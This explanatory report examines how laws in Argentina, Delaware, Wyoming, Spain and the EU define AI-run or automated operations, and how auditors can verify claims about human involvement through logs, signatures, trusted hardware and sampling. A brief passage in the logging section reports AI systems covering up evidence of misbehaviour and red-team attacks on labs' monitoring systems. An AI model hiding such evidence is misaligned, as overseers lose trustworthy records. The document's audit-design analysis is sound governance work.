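Companies had a strong financial incentive to use clickers. If a clicker earns $18 an hour and starts 300 calls in that time, each click costs six cents and might avoid $500 in liability. The companies weren't lying about human intervention, since workers did click, but most people who complain about automated calls would not have noticed the difference.

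The Supreme Court largely ended the argument in *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021) by holding that a device counts as an automatic dialler only if it uses a random or sequential number generator. It noted that all devices need some human intervention and declined to decide "how much automation is too much". A test based on how the equipment works is easier to apply, but it leaves out the many automated systems that call numbers from a stored list.

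Spanish law takes an intermediate approach. *Una cartografía de las actuaciones procesales automatizadas* (Julià-Pijoan, 2026) cites a 2007 law that defined an automated administrative act as one that a programmed system produces without needing a person to intervene in each case. The test is whether the system needs the person, so an act would still be automated if an official added an unnecessary click. The people who programmed the system wouldn't make the act human either, because they didn't intervene in the individual case. A 2023 decree on court procedure also restricts automation by type of task. Courts may automate simple steps that require no legal interpretation, while tools that help with other work remain under human supervision.

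### Incentives in both directions

Companies that used clicker agents paid for just enough human involvement to keep their operations from being classed as automated, which would have exposed them to lawsuits. Companies have the same incentive wherever automation brings legal duties. A company that spends six minutes reviewing each of 1,000 refusals needs 100 hours of staff time. At six seconds each, it needs less than two hours, and it can claim the same exemption under California's rules unless somebody checks.

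Companies have the opposite incentive, to understate human involvement, where automation brings prestige, money or legal privileges. Presto, the drive-through company, had nothing to gain by telling investors about the off-site workers who entered its orders. A law that gave special legal status to companies run by AI would create the same incentive.

One company can face both incentives at once and tell each audience only the facts that benefit the company. A hypothetical lender might tell investors that "AI handles 95% of our loan decisions" and tell a privacy regulator that "a loan officer makes every decision to refuse". Both statements could be true if software alone approves 95% of applications and an officer refuses the rest by clicking through them.

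This is why a self-declared classification is weak evidence. The operator knows more than anyone else about what its staff do, it gains from a particular answer, and terms such as "decision" and "involvement" leave it room to choose that answer without lying outright. A regulator can't apply a single correction, because whether operators overstate or understate their automation depends on who is asking and what follows from the answer. Averaging many companies' declarations doesn't help either, because companies subject to the same law have reason to err in the same direction.

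Some declarations are still useful evidence. A company that tells a privacy regulator its decisions are automated is probably telling the truth, because it accepts extra duties by saying so. Presto's eventual admission about its order-takers is credible for the same reason. Comparing what a company tells investors with what it tells regulators is also an easy way to find claims worth investigating.

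### The case for relying on declarations

Supporters of self-declaration can reply that it costs almost nothing, that authorities can punish false statements, and that many uses of AI, such as writing a shop's product descriptions, don't justify an audit or anything else more elaborate. Even when the stakes are higher, a written declaration gives investigators a specific claim to disprove. New York City would know more about its employers if each had to state whether it used a scoring tool and why the law did or didn't apply.

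Punishment works only if the expected penalty exceeds the gain:

Chance of detection × penalty > gain from a false declaration

How well Local Law 144 deters violations depends heavily on the chance of detection. The maximum penalty is $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation. An employer that used an unaudited tool every day for a year could therefore owe up to $546,500. If an audit cost a hypothetical $20,000, skipping it would save money on average only if the chance of detection were below about 3.7%. The chance may be that low, because the city department receives only about one complaint a year.

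Large penalties can compensate for a low chance of detection, and the Dutch fine may persuade other companies to take Article 22 more seriously. But it came four years after the conduct ended, and the drivers had lost their income in the meantime. Punishing a company for a false claim also requires the claim to be specific enough to disprove. "We keep a human in the loop" is almost impossible to disprove, but a court can test a claim such as "before every deactivation, an employee with the power to reverse it read the file."

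Declarations are therefore reasonable where a false one would do little harm or where the operator has nothing to gain by lying. Both conditions can change after the declaration. A shop might call itself "AI-run" to attract customers, and if that is false, the worst result is a few disappointed visitors. If a government later gave AI-run businesses lower taxes or protection from liability, the shop would gain much more from the same claim, but the claim would be no more reliable.

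## Legal forms for companies run by AI

Some lawmakers want to make "run by AI" a legal status for an entire company. In May 2026, Argentina's government sent Congress a bill to create such a status. A draft written for the legislature of Delaware, the US state where many large companies are registered, would let an AI agent serve as a company's manager.

Company law has not needed to define an AI-run company until now because, under its rules, people act for the company. Directors decide, a representative signs, and courts treat what those people knew and intended as the company's own knowledge and intent. El Cronista, an Argentine business newspaper, explains that the country's current law doesn't provide for a company without people, whether they take part themselves or represent another legal entity. These rules are hard to apply to an agent that picks suppliers and agrees contracts.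 For example, Andon Market's agent could recommend a dismissal, but the employer had to be a company with people in it.

If a legislature wants to give AI-run companies a special name, a different liability rule or an exemption, it has to state which companies qualify, and someone may eventually have to prove that a particular company does. The legislature could avoid this by leaving the law alone and treating the agent as a tool of whoever uses it.

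### What makes a company "Automatizada"

Argentina's proposed *Ley General de Sociedades* (Poder Ejecutivo Nacional, 2026) would overhaul the country's company law and covers automation in one short article. Under Article 14, a company of any type is automated if it does business through autonomous algorithmic systems or AI agents, without requiring employees or "human resources" for its ordinary operation. It must declare this in its charter and include the word "Automatizada" in its name. It is liable with its own assets for any harm its systems cause.

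This test mostly measures who carries out the work, not who sets the direction. Andon Market would fail because people stock the shelves and serve the customers, even though the agent chooses the goods and sets the prices. A company that sells automated market forecasts might pass even if its owner chose every forecasting method, as long as the software ran from day to day without human help.

"Human resources" is broad enough that it should cover contractors in another country, so a company like Presto couldn't qualify by keeping its order-takers off the payroll. "Requiring" and "ordinary operation" are much less precise. Suppose an online seller handles 1,000 orders a day and people intervene in 30 of them. The seller could call those 30 exceptional, or argue that the software would have handled them without help, only less well. Article 14 sets no threshold for deciding this.

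The bill also makes the declaration hard to check. Article 2 forbids public registries to issue resolutions that restrict the law's provisions or attach conditions to them. Article 49 stops them from demanding accounts or other information unless the law provides for it. Anyone could read a company's registry file for free, but Article 7 keeps accounting and business information out of it. A registry clerk could therefore confirm that the charter contains the declaration and the name contains the word, but would have little basis for asking who does the work. Article 14 itself sets no penalty for a false or missing declaration.

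### Which people the original bill required

Press accounts conflict on whether an automated company would need any people. The Next Web (2026) describes the government as trying to attract AI ventures that would rather not have a human board. The same article cites legal commentators who see a "human floor" in the draft, because directors would still be accountable for the actions of any AI they set up or oversee.

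Under Article 14 of the bill, any type of company can be automated. The article does not designate a responsible human or exempt an automated company from the rules for its type. At least one person or legal entity must form the company, the charter must set out how it is administered, and the main types of company must publish their administrators' names. An automated joint-stock company would have to meet the same requirements for directors as any other joint-stock company.

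The bill's explicit requirement for humans is in the part on decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs. A DAO's members hold digital tokens, and its rules run as programs on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls. Articles 258 to 265 make the DAO a separate type of company, and Article 260 requires its administrators to be human. A law firm's summary, Marval's *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*, also treats DAOs and automated companies as separate innovations. A report that the bill requires human administrators is right about DAOs, but Article 14 adds no such requirement for automated companies.

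### Milei's case and Harari's objection

President Javier Milei's government argues mainly that Argentina could attract AI ventures and their investment by offering them a legal form that other countries don't. Federico Sturzenegger, the deregulation minister, told the Senate on 24 June that there was no reason to think these companies would be less safe (Ybarra, 2026, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*).

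Owners of ordinary companies already risk only what they invest, and many directors do very little. People who deal with a company that has "Automatizada" in its name at least get a warning, unlike those who deal with a company that quietly uses AI agents.

According to The Next Web, the historian Yuval Noah Harari objects that removing a clearly accountable human from a company's decisions creates the kind of liability gap that company law exists to prevent. A court can fine a director or, in serious cases, send them to prison. An AI agent has no savings or liberty to lose, so the threat of these penalties gives it no comparable reason to take care.

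The bill gives each side some support. An automated company would still have to pay for the harm it does. Article 3 also lets a court hold members or controllers liable when people use the company to break the law or frustrate others' rights, even without proof that anyone intended fraud. However, Article 30 lets the members set the company's capital at any amount. If an agent caused $500,000 of harm and its company had $5,000, the victim would recover 1% unless a court held the members or controllers liable or found a director at fault. A company with human managers can have just as little money, so automation doesn't create that shortfall. But automation does make it harder to show that a director was at fault, because the director may have had no part in the decision.

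### The August changes and a rival bill

The bill then stalled. Ybarra (2026), in *Senado*, reports that the governing party revived it in committee on 11 August. Specialists gave senators differing views on it, according to La Prensa's *El Senado retomó el debate sobre reforma de la Ley de Sociedades* (2026). By 20 August the government had decided to amend the bill in response to objections. El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) reports that the main change would require each automated company to have a responsible person. The Senate was still discussing the bill then, and it is unclear whether it has since voted on a revised text.

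A "responsible person" could be someone who receives legal papers, someone who pays for harm, or someone with the power to stop the agent. Only the person with the power to stop the agent has to know what it is doing.

A separate, more specific proposal in the lower house, *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana*, would require every automated company to have a human compliance officer who lives in Argentina and answers for the system's lawful operation. If the post stayed vacant for more than 30 days, administrators and members who had tolerated the vacancy would become personally liable for obligations that arose during it. The company would also have to keep records from which an authority or court could reconstruct important automated decisions.

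Under this proposal, the registry could also conduct yearly audits of up to 5% of the companies that had used its simplified procedure, partly to check that their declarations were true. If it audited the full 5% at random, a company would have about a 23% chance of being audited at least once in five years. That may be enough to deter a false declaration if the penalty is large.

The lower-house definition is looser than the government's. It covers companies whose ordinary operation runs "totally or partially" on algorithms or AI, as long as they don't need human employees for everyday tasks. The compliance officer doesn't have to take part in decisions, so a lawyer who had never watched the agent work could hold the post. Having a compliance officer would therefore show who is answerable without showing how much people do in the company.

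### Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company

Under the Delaware House of Representatives' draft *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), an Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC) would have a single owner, called the member, who appoints an AI agent as manager to run the company's affairs and conduct its business. The draft defines an AI agent as software that decides and acts towards predetermined goals "without routine human supervision or intervention". If the company loses its agent, the member must run the business personally and appoint a new agent within 30 days.

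The draft is dated 2 June 2026. It is a proposal with no bill number or named sponsor, and it would need the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house, so it doesn't show what Delaware law allows. The regular session it was written for ended on 30 June. If lawmakers didn't pass it, they would normally have to introduce it again in 2027.

Only participants in a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial with exemptions from particular rules, could form an AIC. The applicant must be an existing Delaware organisation. It must describe what it wants to test, the risks and its plan for winding down, prove that it has enough capital, and swear that it can shut the agent off. A committee that includes the secretary of state and the attorney general decides, usually within 30 days. The applicant doesn't have to estimate how much work people will do.

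Under the trial, an AIC may test its product only with a "counterparty", which the draft defines as an organisation, not an individual. A shop like Andon Market therefore couldn't serve the public as an AIC. Each test can last up to 24 months, and the act expires 36 months after enactment unless lawmakers extend it.

Like the owner of an ordinary limited liability company, the member wouldn't be liable for the AIC's debts merely because of owning it. The draft also adds a less common protection. As long as the AIC has adequate capital, nobody can hold the member liable solely on the theory that the company was acting as the member's agent or instrument. The member loses this protection by using the AIC for fraud or a willful violation of law, or by allowing business that the member knew or should have known was outside the company's stated purpose.

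In return for this protection, the AIC must meet the capital rule. The secretary of state sets a minimum amount, and the company must hold at least that much in cash or near-cash, with total assets greater than its liabilities plus the minimum. If the minimum were $250,000 and the company owed $100,000, it would need more than $350,000 in assets. This meets part of Harari's objection by ensuring there is some money to claim. The draft also presumes that an agent intended its acts and their reasonably foreseeable consequences, so a victim wouldn't have to find a human who had intended the harm.

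**Activity logs.** The manager and the member must each document any action they take in a signed record. If both complied, comparing their records would directly show how much the human owner contributed. But the draft doesn't define an action, so the totals could depend on how finely somebody divides the work. The requirement may also be hard to enforce against the member. Under the draft, a company's failure to observe management formalities isn't by itself a reason to make the member pay its debts, and a court might treat missing records as such a failure. The official who runs the sandbox could inspect the records and end the trial over a violation, but the public couldn't see records held by the state.

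Before dealing with a counterparty, an AIC must identify its owner, give its registration number, explain that liability protections apply, and state that Delaware doesn't endorse the product. It must also give the end date of the trial and say where to complain. Its name must include "Artificial Intelligence Company" or an abbreviation. The counterparty would learn that an AI is supposed to run the company, but not what people do in it, unless the committee also required the company to disclose that.

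### Wyoming's algorithms and the A-corp

Wyoming created a related category in 2021, before the current generation of agents. Its law let a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) register as a limited liability company and describe itself as either member managed, the default, or algorithmically managed. The algorithm was a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that carries out set rules and may involve no AI. A DAO whose smart contract releases money whenever 60% of token holders vote for it could arguably count as algorithmically managed, although people make every decision.

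The Wyoming law required the company to provide a public identifier for its smart contracts, so anyone able to read the code could see what it allowed members to do. An AI agent is harder to inspect in this way, because its code doesn't list the decisions it will make. The law also let an algorithmically managed DAO form only if its smart contracts could be updated, so a company could qualify without being beyond human control.

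The legal scholars Yonathan Arbel, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib propose a legal form for AI agents called the A-corp. Humans would own it and AIs would run it. It would hold property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. The form is intended to address the difficulty of identifying which agent caused a harm when agents can copy themselves, split up and share tasks. The victim would sue the company the agent acted for, and that company would be traceable to its human owners.

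They criticise Argentina's approach because a label alone doesn't supply the registries and cryptographic keys needed to connect an agent's acts to a company and its owners. The criticism is strongest on keys, which Article 14 doesn't mention. Argentina would have registries of companies, including a national one, but Article 14 doesn't require a company to register its agents. Someone who received a fraudulent message from an unidentified agent could search the registry for every company called "Automatizada" without learning which of them, if any, had sent it.

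### Two companies that test the definitions

A company's registration can understate or overstate how much people do in running it. A freight broker could register as run by AI while a dozen contractors secretly set its prices and write the messages that its agent appears to send. Another company could register in the ordinary way, with a human director who approves whatever an AI agent proposes without reading it.

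| Scheme | What someone would have to prove about the broker | What someone would have to prove about the second company |
|---|---|---|
| Argentina's government bill | Its ordinary operation requires the contractors | Its ordinary operation requires nobody, including the director |
| The lower-house bill | Its everyday tasks require human employees | Its everyday tasks require no human employees |
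| Delaware's draft | Its founding certificate was false; to win damages, also that the defendant knew and that relying on it caused a loss | Nothing, because AIC status is optional |
| Wyoming's 2021 law | People, not the smart contract, managed it | Nothing, because DAO status is optional |
| The A-corp | Which company acted and who owns it | Nothing, unless it chose to become an A-corp |

In Argentina, someone accusing the broker would need payment records, messages and completion times like those investigators collected on Nate and Presto. The broker could reply that the contractors were training the software, or that it could have managed without them. Its label might even be accurate under the lower house's wording, because contractors aren't necessarily "employees".

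The label could also help the broker's owners shift blame. Under Delaware's draft, a member who secretly made the decisions could blame the agent for a bad one and claim the protection that comes with AI management. Of these schemes, the draft has the best defence against this. Whoever signs the founding certificate affirms, under penalty of perjury, that an AI agent manages and conducts the business, and the member must correct the certificate if they learn that it is wrong. A member who used the pretence to commit fraud would also lose protection from liability. But the definition of an AI agent rules out only "routine" human supervision, so the two sides would probably argue about how often the contractors stepped in.

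For an A-corp, the pretence matters less to a victim seeking compensation, because if the contractors acted through the company's keys, the company would owe the money whether a person or an AI had made the decision. The pretence would matter a great deal to a regulator or researcher using A-corps to learn what AI can do unaided.

The second company is the hardest to classify under Argentina's Article 14. Its agent can't act until the director clicks to approve, so in one sense its operation requires a person. But if the director would approve anything, a script could do the same job without changing how the company runs. European privacy guidelines discount a human who has no real influence on the outcome, but Article 14 has no such rule. A judge would have to decide whether the operation requires a person. If the judge decided it doesn't, the company would be breaking the law by leaving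 "Automatizada" out of its name.

Under the optional schemes, the second company would stay an ordinary company, with a human director whom a victim could try to sue. That may be better for the victim than having no director. But customers who looked the company up on the public register would find the director's name and nothing about the agent.

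## Ways to verify a claim about human involvement

Someone who doubts a company's "Automatizada" label, or its promise that a person checks every refusal, needs evidence beyond the company's word. Good records of a review can support the claim that a person carried it out. The claim that no person intervened is harder to establish because an auditor has to rule out the many ways people can influence an AI agent, such as typing its replies, editing its memory, using its passwords or answering in place of its language model.

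If an AI agent refunds a customer $80, the operator could show that a clerk reviewed the refund by producing the clerk, the file the clerk opened and a note of the reasons. To show that nobody intervened, the operator would have to account for everyone who could have had access to the agent, including suppliers' staff.

### Tamper-evident logs

A tamper-evident log makes later changes visible. The usual method relies on a hash, a short string that software calculates from a piece of data and that changes if the data changes. The calculation for each entry includes the previous entry's hash:

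Hash of entry n = H(entry n, hash of entry n − 1)

Altering entry 5,000 therefore changes its hash and the hash of every later entry. If the operator gives the latest hash to an outsider every evening, the outsider can detect any later change to that day's entries. The operator could still rewrite the day's entries before handing over the hash, so shorter intervals are safer.

This method shows that nobody altered the recorded events, but it doesn't show that the log includes every event. If a contractor types a reply and the software records "reply sent", the entry is genuine but doesn't show that a person wrote the reply. A worker who logs in to the payment service directly may leave no entry. Outside records can reveal missing actions. If the bank lists 1,012 refunds and the log lists 1,000, the log is missing 12. But this comparison can't reveal whether a person secretly handled any of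 the other 1,000.

The agent may also be able to interfere with its own records. METR's *Updates* page summarises an October 2026 post warning that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, so companies should protect monitoring tools as security-critical infrastructure. The page also lists two three-week exercises in which testers attacked internal monitoring systems at Anthropic and OpenAI and found new vulnerabilities at both. An auditor can similarly test a log by trying to do something without leaving an entry.

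### Signed approvals

A database entry that reads "approved by J. Smith" is weak evidence, because anyone who can edit the database could have typed it. A digital signature is stronger evidence. The reviewer holds a secret key, which software uses to sign a specific proposal, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.

A valid signature proves that someone or something used the signing key on that exact proposal. A reviewer could lend the key to a colleague or store it in a script that signs everything. Requiring a fingerprint for each signature makes this harder, but a person can still press a sensor 500 times without reading anything. The signature should also cover what was on the reviewer's screen, so that an auditor can tell whether the reviewer could have spotted a mistake. Showing that the reviewer used judgment requires other evidence, such as a seeded-flaw test.

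A signature doesn't show whether a person or an AI acted. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes that every action by an A-corp carry a digital certificate, which the human owner first grants to an AI manager. The certificate would identify the company and its owner, but it would look the same if the owner kept a copy and made the decisions personally. The signed activity records in Delaware's draft have the same limitation.

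### Trusted hardware and TEE_HEE

A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is a protected part of a computer where even the machine's administrator can't read or change a running program. The hardware can produce an attestation, which includes a hash of the software and a signature traceable to the chip's manufacturer. Anyone can compare the hash with published code to check which program ran.

An agent called TEE_HEE used this technology to support a claim that no person was intervening. It began posting on X, formerly Twitter, on 29 October 2024, according to Phala's *truth of AI Agent*. Its developers came from the AI company Nous Research and from Teleport/Flashbots. As Nous Research's *setting your pet rock free* explains, a developer who knows an account's password can promise not to use it, but can't prove it. The developers therefore arranged for the agent to have passwords that no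 person had seen:

1. They gave the software inside the TEE the login for an email account. The software checked that the account had no recovery options, then generated a new password and locked them out.
2. The software logged in to X and set another new password. It linked the X account to the email account, and removed any phone number, connected apps and open sessions.
3. Right after the password reset, the hardware produced an attestation that included the X account's name.
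4. The agent then posted every 30 minutes.

Together, the attestation and the published code support a fairly narrow claim, that this program had taken control of the account and the developers didn't have the password. People could still influence the agent. The developers had designed and written the program. The agent had permission to read posts and direct messages, so strangers may have been able to steer it. X could presumably have suspended the account.

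The biggest gap was that the language model ran outside the TEE, through a service called OpenRouter, which the developers trusted to pass on requests faithfully. The posts were half an hour apart, so a person at that service would have had plenty of time to write each one, and the attestation would have looked the same.

The developers could also regain access to the account, because the software would reveal the passwords to an administrator seven days after launch. After that, the original attestation could no longer show that the agent alone controlled the account. The developers could also unplug the machine at any time.

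An agent can run untouched for months without anyone being able to prove it, so Nous Research goes too far in concluding that an AI without such an attestation is "just a sophisticated puppet". An attestation is useful only if people can check it. The post links to the code, but has "TODO" in place of the locations of two of the software images that a checker would need.

Newer cryptography could close the gap at the model service. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a system that lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that this model produced a given response. The proof wouldn't rule out that a person wrote the answer in the prompt and told the model to repeat it. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times. If the cost rises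 in proportion, proving a one-cent response would cost roughly 70 to 95 cents, so an operator might reserve such proofs for disputed cases or a random sample.

### Logging and oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act will make some records compulsory for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically. Articles 19 and 26 require companies that supply or use them to keep the logs they control, normally for at least six months. Article 14 requires a design that lets people understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. Companies that use these systems must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

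These duties don't apply yet. The part of the Digital Omnibus that amends the AI Act is already law, unlike the proposed changes to the GDPR. This amendment postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date covers uses such as hiring and credit, and the later one AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules.

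Even then, the logs may contain little about human involvement. Article 12 concerns events that help to identify risks and monitor the system. It doesn't generally require a record of who reviewed each decision, so a hiring tool's log could comply without naming any reviewers. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must identify the people who verified the results, and two people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Hsu and colleagues also point out that the Act requires human oversight without defining a scale of autonomy, so an auditor can't use the Act to judge how independent a system is.

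### Payroll records and site visits

Logs, signatures and attestations come from systems the operator set up. Payroll records and contractor invoices give an auditor a separate way to find people the operator hasn't mentioned. The operator's bank payments are a better starting point than a staff list because they can reveal suppliers missing from the list. But payments won't show how many people a supplier employs for a fixed fee, so an auditor also has to question suppliers, such as Hi Auto in Presto's case.

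A site visit shows what people do while the auditor is there. An unannounced visit is harder to stage, but a visit to an office in San Francisco won't show what happens at a call centre in Manila. A stronger test is to have the operator block every staff and contractor login for an hour, chosen without warning. If orders stall or take much longer, people were probably doing part of the work. If nothing changes, the agent managed without them for that hour, though it may not have met any hard cases. The test could harm customers, so the agent should hold irreversible actions until the test ends.

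### The limits of METR's access

According to *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI, an organisation that promotes independent AI audits, argues that credible audits require deep, secure access to non-public information. METR's recent work at Anthropic shows that an auditor can learn a lot from such access, though the public may be able to check little of what it finds. METR was studying how much AI had accelerated the company's research, not how much of the research humans did, but an audit of human involvement would need similar records.

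Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment for eleven weeks, or about 27 person-weeks for one question at one company. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on headcount, computing power and AI use.

Although Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose the redactions and state whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. Readers know that this evidence exists but can't judge it. That is a serious loss, because METR says much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations.

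A UK House of Commons committee wrote to Anthropic about the report in November. The company's head of UK and Ireland replied on 4 December that Anthropic would not provide the unredacted version. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, accepts that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify, and calls this a trade-off the company is still assessing.

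The number of redactions is a poor guide to an audit's quality. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that Anthropic could have vetoed their review but redacted nothing. However, they relied solely on the company's internal report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was heavily redacted but drew on far more evidence, and that access helped METR to question the company's judgment. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed its early warning threshold.

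Secrecy doesn't always hinder verification this much. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. That pilot looked at the risk of agents misbehaving inside the companies, and information about that risk may be less useful to competitors than details of how a company speeds up its research.

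Payment can also compromise an auditor. METR takes no payment for this work, but its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* acknowledges that companies have provided access and free tokens, the units in which they meter AI use. An evaluator in this position still depends on companies to grant it access again.

### A worked audit of a 95% claim

A hypothetical online retailer claims that its AI agent makes 95% of its decisions autonomously. An auditor could test the claim for one month in six steps.

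The auditor counts each message sent, refund paid, price changed or order placed as one decision. A decision is autonomous if no person wrote, changed or approved it before it took effect. The retailer's log contains 20,000 decisions, and staff approved 1,000 of them, so the log supports the claim. The retailer gives the auditor a hash of the log before learning which entries the auditor will inspect.

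**Comparing the log with outside records can reveal missing actions.** Records from the bank and the email provider show another 400 actions, which staff took by logging in to those services directly. This brings the month's total to 20,400 decisions, of which at most 19,000, or 93.1%, were autonomous.

**A reviewer can compare the log with the hours staff were paid for.** The retailer paid employees and contractors for 500 hours. The 1,000 approvals and 400 direct actions in the log account for 140 hours at six minutes each, and data labelling accounts for another 340. The remaining 20 hours could cover 200 hidden interventions at the same pace, or 1,200 at one minute each.

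**Sample cases.** The auditor draws 300 of the 19,000 supposedly autonomous decisions at random. For each one, the auditor checks the agent's inputs and outputs, who was logged in at the time, and the suppliers' records. None shows undisclosed human work. If a fraction p of the decisions did involve such work, the chance of drawing 300 without any would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

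(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The auditor can therefore state with 95% confidence that the rate of undisclosed human work is below about 1%. (This 95% is unrelated to the retailer's claim.) That makes 1,200 hidden interventions very unlikely, since they would be 6.3% of the 19,000 decisions, but a rate just under 1% would still allow about 189.

The limit holds only if the auditor would recognise any hidden work in the sampled cases. If the checks would detect only half of it, the limit doubles to about 2%. The sample must also be random, because the retailer could easily find 300 clean cases if it chose them itself. If people secretly handle only the few largest orders, a random sample will probably miss them, so the auditor should check all the largest orders separately.

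**Testing the reviewers.** Staff changed or rejected 80 of the 1,000 proposals sent for approval. Over the following weeks, the auditor deliberately adds 100 flaws to proposals, and staff catch 60% of them, give or take about 10 percentage points. The reviewers do catch errors, but they miss around four in ten.

**Report a range.** The lower end of each range below allows for the 189 hidden interventions that the sample couldn't rule out.

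| Measure | Decisions | Autonomous share |
|---|---|---|
| The retailer's own log | 19,000 of 20,000 | 95% |
| No person involved before the decision took effect | 18,811 to 19,000 of 20,400 | 92.2% to 93.1% |
| No person changed the outcome | 19,731 to 19,920 of 20,400 | 96.7% to 97.6% |

The retailer's figure overstates observed autonomy and understates effective autonomy. The auditor should publish both ranges, along with the catch rate and the assumption that the checks would have detected hidden work.

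### Cost, privacy and trade secrets

If each sampled case takes 20 minutes, the 300 cases take 100 hours. Reducing the upper limit from 1% to 0.1% would require about 3,000 clean cases and 1,000 hours. If the rest of the audit takes another 100 hours and the auditor charges $100 an hour, the 300-case audit costs $20,000. That is far too much to spend on verifying a shop's advertising slogan, but a small expense for an investor about to put in $40 million.

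The checks also intrude on people's privacy, because the auditor has to read customers' messages and examine when workers logged in. Opening only the sampled cases and replacing workers' names with numbers would reduce the intrusion. Recording reviewers' screens all day would give better evidence that they opened each file, but not that they thought about it. A seeded-flaw test gives more relevant evidence with much less surveillance.

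An auditor can publish the human share without revealing the agent's prompts or the suppliers' names, so trade secrecy is easier to handle here than it is for research methods. Hsu and colleagues suggest a cryptographic commitment for evidence that has to stay confidential. The operator could publish a hash of the evidence, and a court that later obtained the evidence could use the hash to confirm that nobody had changed it. The public still couldn't assess the evidence in the meantime.

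The right amount of proof depends on what the classification decides and which way the operator would gain by misstating it.

| What depends on the claim | Likely misstatement | Reasonable proof |
|---|---|---|
| A shop's marketing | Too little human involvement | A written definition of the claim |
| An investment | Too little | Logs compared with contractor payments, and a random sample |
| Exemption from rules on automated decisions | Too much | Records of what reviewers saw and changed, and seeded-flaw tests by an outsider |
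| Liability protection for an AI-run company | Too little | Repeated independent audits, unannounced login blocks, and log hashes that an outsider holds |

A claim about human involvement should be rated by its weakest evidence. Hsu and colleagues rate a system on four separate parts of the claim and use the lowest level as its overall assurance. By the same reasoning, if an operator has perfect attestations for its software but has only declared that it uses no contractors, its overall claim is still self-declared. Evidence also goes out of date, so an audit result should lapse when the model or its tools change, as Feng and colleagues' autonomy certificates do, and also when the operator hires a new supplier.

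Lawmakers can make verification easier by choosing a claim that an audit can test. No sample can show that people never intervene, so even an honest company could not prove it. If the rule instead allowed people to intervene in up to 1% of a defined set of decisions, the company could prove that it complied and an auditor could check.
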